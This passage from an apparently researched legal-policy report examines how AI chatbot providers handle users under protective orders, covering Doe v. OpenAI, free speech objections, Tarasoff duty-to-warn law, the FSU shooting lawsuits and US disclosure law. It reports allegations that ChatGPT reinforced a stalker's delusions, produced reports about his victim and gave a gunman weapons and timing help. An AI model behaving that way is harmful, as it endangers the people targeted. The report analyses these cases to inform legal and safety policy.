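Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the order for the chats. The order may matter more to the lawsuit than the suspension, because it lets Doe's lawyers check her allegations about what ChatGPT told the user.

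OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. This is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe five months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts "with current information" and was reviewing her filing. The statement did not address the November notice.

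A California judge deciding on a temporary order considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. Doe feared for her life, and OpenAI had already suspended the accounts, so Kahn's order burdened the company very little. The order therefore does not show that he accepted the negligent entrustment claim.

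News coverage doesn't make clear what happened at the May 6 hearing or whether the suspension is still in force. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that California has since grouped several lawsuits about GPT-4o before the same San Francisco court. Doe's suit also concerns GPT-4o, but it is unclear whether the group includes it.

### Eugene Volokh's First Amendment objection

Volokh noticed that Doe's lawyers did not discuss a man's right to free speech when they asked a judge to cut him off from ChatGPT. People use ChatGPT to write letters, essays and complaints to the government, and a ban stops them from using it for any of these.

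Volokh's objection does not apply to a ban that OpenAI chooses to impose. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can close a customer's account without violating it. Volokh argues that the amendment does apply when a judge, who is part of the government, orders the company to close the account. He cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission acted unconstitutionally when it pressed distributors to stop selling books it considered objectionable, even though it had not seized any. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on their behalf.

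A company can ban a user within minutes and without proof, but it can reverse the ban just as fast, as OpenAI did in August. If a judge has ordered the ban, the company risks contempt of court by letting the user back in. This is why Doe still wanted a court order after OpenAI had suspended the accounts.

At the hearing, OpenAI raised the man's rights and relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), according to Volokh's account on The Volokh Conspiracy, which was based on his research assistant's notes. North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites that children could join. Lester Packingham broke the law by posting on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it prohibited far more speech than was necessary to protect children. OpenAI argued that an order keeping someone off ChatGPT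 for every purpose, including looking up information, is too broad for the same reason.

The comparison is useful but far from exact. North Carolina's law applied to thousands of people and a large part of the internet, and violators could go to prison. Kahn's order concerned one man and one company for about three weeks. The man could still use Gemini or Claude, and trying to log in to ChatGPT would not be a crime. On the other hand, Packingham had a criminal conviction, whereas a court had dismissed the charges against Doe's former boyfriend without a trial.

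Volokh also objects that nobody heard from the man, and this is harder to answer. The man was not a party to the lawsuit. OpenAI mentioned his rights, but it had already suspended his account and was defending itself against claims that it had helped him, so it was a poor substitute for his own lawyer. A respondent to an ex parte protective order also loses some freedom before he can speak, but he soon gets a hearing. The May 6 hearing was to be between Doe and OpenAI, so the man could have gone unheard for as long as the ban lasted.

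Volokh accepts that the government can limit the speech of people in jail or in a mental hospital, and that an emergency ban might be justified if a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell. A court had found Doe's former boyfriend mentally unfit for trial, but no court had found him guilty.

A judge could reduce the problem by inviting the user to the hearing and appointing someone to represent him if he is too unwell to represent himself. The judge could also issue a narrower order. In *Packingham*, the Supreme Court suggested that a state could bar sex offenders from contacting children or using a website to gather information about them. Similarly, a judge could order OpenAI to stop the man from generating material about Doe while letting him ask about sleep apnea. Such an order would be harder for OpenAI to carry out than a complete ban, but it would leave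 him free to do almost everything the First Amendment protects.

The protective order case, where the respondent is already a party, may be an even better place to deal with the matter. The protected person could ask the judge to forbid him to use an AI service to track her or write reports about her. She could then send the order to the provider, which could restrict his account under its own rules. The respondent would get a hearing first, and no court would order the company to silence anyone.

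Volokh also asks whether a court could ban someone from Gmail for using it to commit crimes. Losing Gmail would probably do more damage than losing an AI assistant, since many people need their email address to reach their bank, doctor or employer. But as people rely more on assistants for work and correspondence, losing one will look more like losing an email account, and the argument for limited restrictions will get stronger.

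### Social media and dating apps

On social media, a victim can usually act without persuading the company to investigate. Instagram, for example, lets people block an account, along with other accounts the same person has or creates, without a protective order. Blocking would not have helped with the psychological reports about Doe, because her former boyfriend produced them in his own ChatGPT account, where she had nothing to block.

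A closer comparison is *Herrick v. Grindr*. Starting in 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend allegedly created fake profiles in his name on Grindr, a dating app, and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick obtained a protective order, and he and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. He said Grindr sent only automated replies. According to his lawsuit, Scruff, a rival app where the same thing had happened, removed the fake profiles within about a day and blocked the devices used to create them.

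A New York judge ordered Grindr to disable the profiles in January 2017, but a federal judge declined to extend the order a month later. The federal courts then dismissed Herrick's claims, largely under Section 230, the statute that also protected Yelp. Herrick's protective order bound only his former boyfriend, so he could not use it to make Grindr act. If his account of Scruff is right, though, that smaller company investigated and responded quickly without a court order.

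### A workable notice procedure

A provider could handle protective orders much better than OpenAI handled Doe's notice without hiring many investigators. It should let a protected person upload the order, with any home or work address blacked out, and proof that the respondent has received it. She should also give the email address or phone number he uses, because a name alone could lead the provider to the wrong person. A private company can't search the police databases, but its staff can ask the court clerk whether a case number is genuine.

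The order makes the reviewer's job easier. Instead of having to predict whether the user is violent, the reviewer can check whether he has used the account to contact the protected person, look for her or produce material about her. But the provider shouldn't insist on an order. Doe did not mention one in November, and her notice was specific enough to check. A victim without an order could support her report with a police report or the messages themselves. (Some people will send false notices, so the provider has to examine this evidence and not simply count it.)

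One reviewer should be responsible for each case and able to see everything the company knows about the user. In Doe's case, OpenAI knew about the August ban, the man's strange emails and her notice, but there is no sign that anyone considered them together. She received a reply from general support signed only "Jamar", with no direct contact or case number. Reviewers may not want to give their full names to people involved in a stalking case, but a case number and a direct contact address would work almost as well.

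The provider also needs a deadline. The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image posted without consent. Reviewing months of chats takes longer than looking at a photograph, so a provider might use the first 48 hours to confirm the order and limit the account, then take another week to reach a decision. A notice that describes a threat of violence should go to a reviewer the same day.

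The provider can start with limits well short of a ban. It could prevent the assistant from writing about the protected person, searching for her, or sending messages on the user's behalf. It could also turn off public links to his chats, since Doe's former boyfriend used such a link to share at least one report. The user could still get help with other things, such as his taxes, so he would lose little if the notice turned out to be false. These limits are easier to evade than a ban, because he could call her "my ex" or change her name, and the provider should suspend him if he tries. But users can evade bans too, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did by returning to ChatGPT with a second account.

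The provider should ask the protected person whether the timing is safe before it restricts the account. A respondent who finds his account restricted will probably guess who complained, and he may retaliate against her. She might want a day's notice so she can go to stay with a friend or tell the police.

The user needs a way to appeal. He may be able to prove that the order has ended, or that the provider has confused him with someone of the same name. Copyright law offers one model. When a user disputes a copyright complaint, the website can restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. The delay would be useful here, but requiring the protected person to sue would not, because some abusers use lawsuits to force victims to keep dealing with them. A second reviewer should decide instead, after giving the protected person a chance to respond.

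Doe wants the court to stop OpenAI from reversing safety decisions "without documented review and justification". This request seems modest. A written explanation might have shown whether the August reviewer had ruled out only the weapons concern or had also looked at the rest of the account. It would also have helped whoever read her notice in November. The provider should also be careful about how it tells a user that he has his account back, because Doe alleges that OpenAI's apology made her former boyfriend more certain that he was right about everything.

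Finally, the victim needs to know what the provider decided. OpenAI refused to tell Doe what it had done because of the man's privacy, but telling her "We have restricted the account you reported" would have revealed almost nothing she didn't know. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires services that host users' content to inform people who report illegal material of their decisions, although how far this applies to chatbots is unsettled. Before confirming that an account exists, the provider should require proof that the person asking is connected to the case. Otherwise a stalker could send a false notice to find out which assistant his victim uses.

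A respondent's chats need more protection than the fact that his account is restricted, and a protected person who wants them as evidence will usually have to ask a court. Under a policy published on April 24, OpenAI (2026) notifies users before it discloses their data in a civil case, where this is legally possible and appropriate. The respondent could therefore learn that she is collecting evidence against him, so her lawyer should consider asking the judge to delay the notification.

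## The case for warning the police or the person at risk

A man who has lost his ChatGPT account can still drive to his ex-wife's house, and she may not know he is coming. People who favor warnings think a provider with good reason to expect an attack should tell the police, the person at risk, or both, and many want the law to require it. They usually start from a fifty-year-old California case about a psychologist and his patient.

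### Tarasoff v. Regents

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore told the campus police and asked them to help get Poddar committed to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter Moore had sent them, ordered the copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and dropped the plan to confine Poddar. Nobody told Tarasoff about the threat. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on October 27 he killed her.

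These are her parents' allegations, as described in the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A trial court had dismissed their lawsuit, so the justices had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether they gave the parents a legal claim.

US law generally doesn't require anyone to control another adult or to warn the people he might hurt. A train passenger who overhears a murder plot isn't liable for staying silent. The main exception is for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Moore and his colleagues had such a relationship only with Poddar, but four of the seven justices decided that this was enough to create a duty. Those justices compared the therapists to doctors whom courts had held liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

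Under the majority's rule, a therapist who determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning her, telling the police or taking some other step. Moore had told the police, but the court still let the parents argue that the therapists should have warned Tarasoff too, since they knew Poddar was free. The campus police had no duty to warn her themselves, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. The police are the only people OpenAI says it warns when an adult user threatens someone else.

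The therapists' side made two objections that critics of AI reporting still make. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional groups argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that a mistaken warning does far less damage to a patient than locking him up, and called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. The therapists also argued that patients need confidentiality. The majority concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but agreed that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them, and that any disclosure should be discreet.

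Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would have dropped the court's standard for what a therapist should have predicted, because he thought psychiatry had no reliable standards for predicting violence. He also doubted that the therapists needed to do more than tell the police.

Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, dissented. Clark thought the legislature had already chosen confidentiality over warnings in its law on mental health treatment. He also argued that warnings would cause "a net increase in violence". Some potentially violent people would avoid therapy, others would hold back what they were thinking, and patients who learned that their therapist had reported them would stop trusting him. An economist later tested this prediction against homicide rates and found some support for it. Clark also expected therapists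 afraid of lawsuits to commit harmless patients to hospitals. An AI company has less treatment to disrupt than a psychiatrist does, but warnings raise much the same worry that people will stop confiding.

### Which victims later courts protected

Tarasoff was easy to identify, but four years later the same court decided a case in which the victim was not, *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a boy from custody to his mother, although he had said that if he got out he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no specific child and a general warning to the neighborhood would have done little good. Justice Tobriner, who wrote the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented.

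California's legislature adopted a similar limit in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

Courts have since had to decide who can communicate the threat. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), a former police officer named Geno Colello was distraught that his ex-girlfriend was seeing another man, Keith Ewing. Colello told his father that he was thinking of harming Ewing, and his father told Colello's therapist, David Goldstein. Colello spent a night in a psychiatric hospital, and the day after he left, he killed Ewing and himself. A California appeals court held that a threat passed on by a close relative to help with the patient's treatment could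 trigger the duty, even if the patient never told the therapist about it. If a court applied *Ewing* to an AI company, a report from a user's close relative could also trigger the duty, even if the company argued that only what the user types should count.

Washington has gone further. Jan DeMeerleer had seen a psychiatrist for years and had sometimes described thoughts of suicide and killing, but he had not named his former girlfriend, Rebecca Schiering, as a target. In 2010 he killed her and one of her sons, tried to kill another, and then killed himself. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that the psychiatrist's duty extended to foreseeable victims, even if the patient had not threatened a specific person. The court left a jury to decide whether Schiering and her sons were foreseeable victims.

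Many other states have adopted some version of the rule. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that recognize no such duty in any form. If an AI company with users in all fifty states owed a similar duty, it would often not know which state's rule applied to a conversation.

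### Anat Lior's argument

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts could extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies. Lior reads the duty as applying to anyone who has special knowledge of a serious danger and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it. AI companies increasingly have that knowledge, because people tell chatbots about their relationships and violent thoughts, and the companies already run software that flags worrying conversations.

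Lior adds that a duty to warn would burden an AI company less than a therapist. A therapist who warns a victim has to break a professional promise of confidentiality, while an AI company has made no comparable promise and US privacy law restricts it much less. Lior thinks weak online privacy, which critics usually treat as a failure of the law, could help public safety here.

A duty to warn would also let courts avoid some hard technical questions. Plaintiffs who sue over a chatbot often have to argue that it is a "product" and that its design was defective. A defect is hard to show when nobody can fully explain why a model wrote what it did. In a failure-to-warn case, a court can instead ask what the company's staff knew and whether they responded reasonably.

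One of Lior's examples is a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself in 2025 after forming a romantic attachment to Gemini. According to the lawsuit, Google's systems flagged Gavalas's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but nobody restricted it. Lior would consider extending the duty to cover suicide and suggests that adults might have to name an emergency contact when they use a chatbot. An emergency contact would not help a protected person much, because a respondent is unlikely to name her and in many cases shouldn't.

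A few weeks later, Lior (2026) proposed a narrower duty in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*. It would apply only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, and it could start with the most serious and credible threats. Darren Zhou's chats about killing his ex-girlfriend would easily have met this test. OpenAI did report him, but under its own policy, so it could stop making such reports at any time.

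### Whether a provider has a special relationship with its users

California's Supreme Court made clear in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a foreseeable danger does not by itself create a duty to protect, a question the *Tarasoff* court did not have to decide. Someone who sues over a failure to protect must show a special relationship or some other recognized basis for the duty before a court considers how foreseeable the harm was.

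A provider's relationship with a user resembles a therapist's in some ways. It can last for years and involve very personal conversations, and the provider can end it. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who wonders whether a therapist's duty would be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". Brett Dadig, the Pittsburgh stalker, said he used ChatGPT as a substitute for a therapist.

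But a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, examines him and is trained to assess him. OpenAI lets hundreds of millions of people open accounts, and most of them want help with tasks such as homework and spreadsheets. If the duty depended on a user treating the chatbot as a therapist, the company would owe a protected person more when the respondent confided his feelings than when he planned an attack in a few unemotional sentences.

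Lior's point about confidentiality removes a reason not to warn, but it also creates a problem for the argument. Therapists have to keep secrets because their relationship with a patient is unusually close, and the *Tarasoff* court based the duty to protect on that same special relationship. If an AI company is too distant from its users to owe them a therapist's confidentiality, a court may decide it is also too distant to be responsible for what they do.

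Courts have been reluctant to find such a relationship online. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the operator of a social website owed no duty of care to a man who died after using the site to find a drug dealer. The court reasoned that the site's features were neutral tools and had not created the risk. A chatbot that writes its own answers is less neutral, particularly if it encourages the user.

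A victim might therefore do better to argue, as Jane Doe's lawyers do in her case against OpenAI, that the company created the danger, because that argument doesn't require a special relationship. Judge Anne Conway accepted a similar argument at an early stage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) explains that she found the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. But the case concerned harm to the user, and the argument works only where the chatbot contributed to the danger. It would not cover a respondent who told ChatGPT that he was going to his ex-wife's house while it was helping him with his taxes.

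Section 230, which protects websites from liability for other people's words, might be less of an obstacle to a claim over a failure to warn than to other claims. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman said a networking site for models knew two men were using it to find women to drug and rape, and had not warned her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because the company could have warned users without removing or editing anything. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn.

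### What counts as knowledge

A company stores a threat as soon as the user types it, but it can't reasonably be said to know everything it stores. A classifier may then flag the message, an employee may read it, or someone outside the company may report the user. Lior's narrower proposal would impose a duty only after both a flag and a human review. Under this rule, the 38 flags on Gavalas's account might have created no duty if nobody at Google had looked at them.

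A company could then avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Lior recognizes this danger and expects courts would reject deliberate ignorance, given how clear the evidence of serious harm has become. They might, but deliberate ignorance is hard to tell from an ordinary business decision. A small company that never built a threat classifier may have been avoiding liability, protecting its users' privacy or simply saving money.

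*Tarasoff* holds therapists responsible for dangers they should have recognized. Courts can judge what a therapist should have recognized by looking at the profession's normal practice, but AI companies have no agreed standard for how many chats to scan, how quickly to review a flag, or what training a reviewer needs. Mosk's objection to the majority's rule is therefore stronger against AI companies than it was against psychiatrists. A legislature or regulator could write a standard, and courts could then ask whether a company had met it.

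Companies would find it harder to avoid knowledge that comes from outside, such as Doe's notice to OpenAI. If a duty began with a specific notice of abuse, a company could not escape it by switching off its classifiers, although it might be tempted to make its reporting form hard to find. Such a duty would also miss victims who, like Tarasoff, don't know that anyone is planning to hurt them.

### How a protective order identifies the victim

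Many users who write about violence never say whom they want to hurt, and Lior treats this as a serious obstacle to a duty to warn. Van Dort reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. The chats described scenarios involving gun violence, but if they named no victim, *Thompson* would count against a duty to warn anyone in particular.

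A protective order largely removes this obstacle. Suppose a respondent writes, "She'll be sorry she went to that judge." On its own, the message doesn't identify the woman. If the provider has a copy of the order, its staff know her full name, perhaps her date of birth, and that a judge has already considered whether this man is a danger to her. She is at least as identifiable as Tarasoff was to Moore, who had only his patient's description.

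The order also means that a reviewer doesn't always have to predict whether someone will become violent. If the same respondent writes that he is parked outside her office, and the order requires him to stay 100 yards away from it, he is probably already violating the order, and she might want to know.

The provider needs the order itself, or at least its details, to get this benefit. If the user has only mentioned "a restraining order from my ex", the provider knows that someone has asked a court for protection but may not know who. The user may also be more dangerous to people the order doesn't cover. An order protecting Colello's ex-girlfriend would probably not have named Ewing, her new partner. Judges can include children and other household members, though, so an order for Schiering might have covered her sons.

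The other objections to a duty to warn still apply when a user is under a protective order. The order doesn't give the provider a special relationship with the respondent, and it is weak evidence that the respondent intends any immediate harm. If providers treated every order as proof of danger, they would warn many protected people about respondents who only had practical questions, such as how to get their furniture back.

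### The Florida State University lawsuits

On April 17, 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a student, killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of those killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave Ikner information about weapons, timing and location, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

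In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Joshi alleges that Ikner's conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning to hurt people, and that OpenAI should therefore have built a product that alerted a person when the police might need to investigate. Her lawyers do not accuse reviewers of reading a plan and ignoring it, so the claim is about what OpenAI should have known. Mosk would have rejected such a claim even against psychiatrists, and it would probably fail under Lior's narrower proposal. Joshi's other claims, about the help ChatGPT gave, do not depend on anyone at OpenAI having read the chats.

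In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting. The company argued that it could not have known of the gunman's plan and that it owed no one a warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports. If the court accepted the second argument, OpenAI would owe no warning even in a case like Zhou's, where its staff had read the plan and knew who the victim was.

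A duty like the one in *Tarasoff* is hard to argue for in Florida. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose one on psychiatrists, partly because violence is hard to predict. Since 2019, Florida statutes have required psychiatrists to tell the police about a patient's specific threat to kill or seriously injure an identifiable person, if they judge that the patient has the apparent intent and ability to carry it out imminently. The police must then take appropriate action, which can include notifying the intended victim. Even if a judge applied this rule to OpenAI by analogy, it would require that Ikner had threatened someone identifiable, and a crowd outside a student union may not qualify.

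A plaintiff in Florida can instead rely, as the plaintiff in *Garcia* did, on the state's broad rule that people who create a foreseeable risk must take care to limit it. Joshi's lawyers say ChatGPT explained how to use the guns, so they have reason to lead with OpenAI's own conduct.

The widow filed her reply in October. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the company can't use the First Amendment to protect its conduct. A free speech defense would fit her claims about ChatGPT's answers better than her claim that OpenAI failed to warn the police. No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss had been reported by early December 2026.

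Other cases might produce an answer first. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Florida has also sued the company, accusing it of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

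A lawsuit in California may be more useful to protected people, because the victim was a specific person the user knew. The estate of a woman killed by her son, who had been using ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI in state court. In April 2026, a judge allowed a separate federal case by the son's estate to continue, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The judge was deciding whether the two cases could run at the same time, and did not address whether OpenAI should have warned the mother.

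### What US law lets a provider disclose

A company that wants to warn someone must also check that the law allows it. The Stored Communications Act generally bars the services it covers from revealing what their customers write, but section 2702(b)(8) of Title 18 makes an exception for life-threatening emergencies. Van Dort notes that OpenAI's disclosure policy follows this standard closely, and that no US law requires a provider to use the exception.

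The exception covers disclosures to "a governmental entity", so it allows OpenAI to send a respondent's threats to the police but not to his ex-wife. Even a vague message to her, such as "One of our users says he is going to kill you", might not be allowed. Federal law defines the contents of a communication as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of it, and that message reveals the substance of what he wrote.

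A provider can tell her some other things. Section 2702(c)(6) lets it share non-content records with anyone outside the government, so it could probably confirm that a certain person has an account or that it has suspended him. It can also reveal contents if the user consents. A company might argue that he consented by accepting terms that allow disclosures to protect other people, but courts don't always treat a clause that few users read as real consent.

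All this assumes that the act covers chatbots, which is doubtful. Congress wrote it for two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as an email provider does. A remote computing service stores or processes customers' data for them. ChatGPT isn't much like email, because the user writes to the company's software, not to another person. It looks more like a remote computing service, but the act protects data held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. Many AI companies reserve the right to use chats to train their models, which may take those chats outside the act.

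If the act doesn't apply, a provider has more freedom to warn the victim, although its privacy policy and state privacy laws may limit what it can say. A cautious provider will probably assume that the act applies and tell only the police. Congress could settle the matter by extending the emergency exception to cover warnings to the person in danger, limited to the information she needs to stay safe.

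Canada's privacy law for businesses already lets a company disclose personal information to "a person who needs the information because of an emergency" that threatens someone's life, health or security. But the company must then inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. This could endanger a protected person, because the respondent would learn of the warning while she was still deciding where to go.

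### Telling the police or telling the victim

Unlike a warned victim, police officers can look up the protective order, find out whether the respondent owns a gun, visit him, and arrest him if he has broken the order. They are also used to sorting serious threats from empty ones. If a report turns out to be false, the victim may never have to hear about it. In Zhou's case, officers also found her and collected her evidence, which OpenAI could not have done.

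But a police visit can cause harm. OpenAI has raised the concern that officers may visit and investigate people who have broken no law, and Van Dort adds that their arrival can frighten someone and make the situation more dangerous. That risk is greater if the user is suicidal or has a gun. Some victims also have reason to distrust the police. The respondent may be an officer, or the victim may worry about her immigration status.

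The police may also do nothing. In June 1999, Jessica Gonzales of Castle Rock, Colorado, had a protective order against her husband when he took their three daughters from outside her house. She called the police repeatedly that evening and went to the station after midnight, but they made no serious effort to find him. He killed the girls before going to the station himself, where he died in a shootout with officers. The Supreme Court held in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order. A provider that tells only the police relies, as Moore did with the campus police, on people who often have no legal duty to the victim.

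A direct warning lets the victim decide what to do. She could stay with a friend, tell her children's school, or change the time she leaves work. She also knows the respondent much better than any reviewer does. If he writes that he will be "at the lake on Sunday", she may be the only person who realizes that her mother lives there.

The hard part of warning the person at risk is reaching her safely. The provider may have only an address the respondent typed into a chat, which could be old or someone else's. An unexpected email from an AI company about a murder plot looks like a scam. If the respondent can read her messages, he could learn from the warning that she knows about the plot. The *Tarasoff* majority mostly weighed the harm a mistaken warning does to the patient, but a woman who moves house or leaves her job because of a false alarm is seriously harmed too.

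For a threat of serious violence, the provider should usually tell the police immediately and ask them to contact the victim and confirm that they have reached her. It should give them her name, the details of the order and enough of the conversation, including the assistant's replies, to judge the threat. If nobody confirms within a few hours, the provider should try another police agency and, where the law allows, contact her itself.

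A provider can more easily help a protected person who has already sent it her order, because it can ask her in advance how she wants to hear about a threat. She could choose a call to a safe phone number, or a message through a lawyer or victims' advocate. She may also prefer that the provider not call the police over a nonviolent breach, such as leaving flowers on her porch. The provider could respect that choice and still report a threat to kill her.

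### Laws and bills on reporting threats

Most of these laws and proposals let the company decide whether to report. Where the law requires a report, the threshold varies considerably.

| Law or bill | When it applies | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Tell the authorities promptly | In force for hosting services |
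| German Criminal Code, section 138 | Credible knowledge of a planned murder or certain other serious crimes | Tell the authorities or the person threatened | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Companies that notify the police about users | Publish the criteria and totals; no duty to report | In committee |
| Canada's business privacy law | Emergency threatening life, health or security | Nothing; disclosure is optional | In force |
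| US Stored Communications Act | Danger of death or serious physical injury | Nothing; disclosure is optional | In force |
| California and New York laws on companion chatbots | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to crisis services | In force |

The European rule has the lowest threshold. A hosting service must report a suspicion that a crime of this kind has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, even if the threat isn't imminent. A respondent's plan to ambush his ex-wife next month would qualify, but a plan to send her a birthday card would not, even if it breached an order. The service has to report only what it becomes aware of, so the rule doesn't require companies to search for threats and may give them a reason not to. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, since hosting normally means storing what users provide, and a chatbot generates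 half of the conversation itself.

Germany's law long predates chatbots and applies to people in general. Someone who credibly learns of a planned murder while there is still time to prevent it, and tells neither the authorities nor the person threatened, can go to prison for up to five years. The law could apply to an employee who read a plan like Zhou's. Unusually, a warning to the victim satisfies it just as well as a report to the police. It doesn't cover ordinary stalking or most breaches of protective orders.

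A U.S. state that wanted to require reports of threats might face federal opposition. Rinkerman notes that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome. Congress has not settled whether a duty to report threats would be among them.

Van Dort proposes a federal duty modeled on the reporting of child sexual abuse material. Providers that fail to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children face fines of up to $850,000. Under the proposal, companies would send seriously threatening content to a similar tipline, where experts would decide whether to tell the police. Companies would no longer have to make difficult decisions alone, and a senior executive could not quietly overrule the safety team. But if companies sent everything their software flagged, the tipline could receive a huge number of harmless chats.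 Tipline staff might also need a warrant to read chats that no company employee had read. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the national center as part of the government and held that it had conducted a search when it opened a man's email.

A public tipline would have a large advantage over a private company in handling protective orders, because Congress could give the tipline's staff access to the order registries that police use. Staff could then check whether the "Anna" in a threatening chat had an order against the user, what it prohibited, and how to reach her.

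## How well a dangerous user can be told from a harmless one

A provider that closes an account or calls the police acts on a prediction about someone its staff have never met. How often such predictions are wrong depends partly on the detection method and the share of users who are dangerous.

### How often respondents breach orders

Many respondents breach their orders, but estimates of how many vary widely. TK Logan's chapter in Fleury-Steiner, Hefner and Miller's *Civil Court Responses to Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse* (2020) gives a range of 23% to 70% across two decades of research. An older analysis of 32 studies found an average of 40%. An important reason the estimates differ is that researchers asked different people.

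Police records understate how often people breach protective orders. BOCSAR's *Apprehended Domestic Violence Orders in NSW* (2026), from the New South Wales crime statistics agency, covers about 39,000 orders that began in 2024 and stayed in force for at least a year. Police took action over breaches of 21.4% of these orders within the first 12 months. When Logan interviewed women who had orders, about half said the order had been breached within six months, and only 65% of those women had told the police. At those rates, police would hear about breaches by roughly a third of all people under orders, and they wouldn't act on every report.

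*The Effectiveness of Protection Orders in Reducing Recidivism in Domestic Violence* (Cordier et al., 2019) combined 25 studies and found the same gap between victims' reports and police reports. Breaches were less common among respondents with no arrests for violence and among those who did not stalk. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, so these patterns are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

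Breaches tend to come early. Of the New South Wales respondents who breached an order in its first year, 29% did so within a month and more than half within three months. An assistant has more reason to be careful with a user who received an order last week than with one whose order has been in force for two years without a breach.

Logan also asked women why they thought their former partners had breached the orders. About 36% said the man was trying to harass, monitor or control them, or that he treated the order as unimportant, and 27% thought he wanted to talk or get back together. Software that looks for anger would probably miss many of the men who wanted to reconcile, because their messages sound like apologies.

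A provider also can't predict violence simply by counting breaches, because a breach is different from an assault. *The long and short of it* (Teperski and Boiteux, 2023) compared two-year orders with one-year orders in New South Wales. People under the longer orders were more likely to breach them but less likely to commit a proven domestic violence offense.

### How often stalking turns violent

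*Violence risk factors in stalking and obsessional harassment* (Rosenfeld, 2004) combined 13 studies of 1,155 people and found that 38.7% had been violent. Later research on more than 5,000 people put the figure at about 35%. Violence here includes pushing and grabbing. Serious violence seems much rarer, at around 6% of cases.

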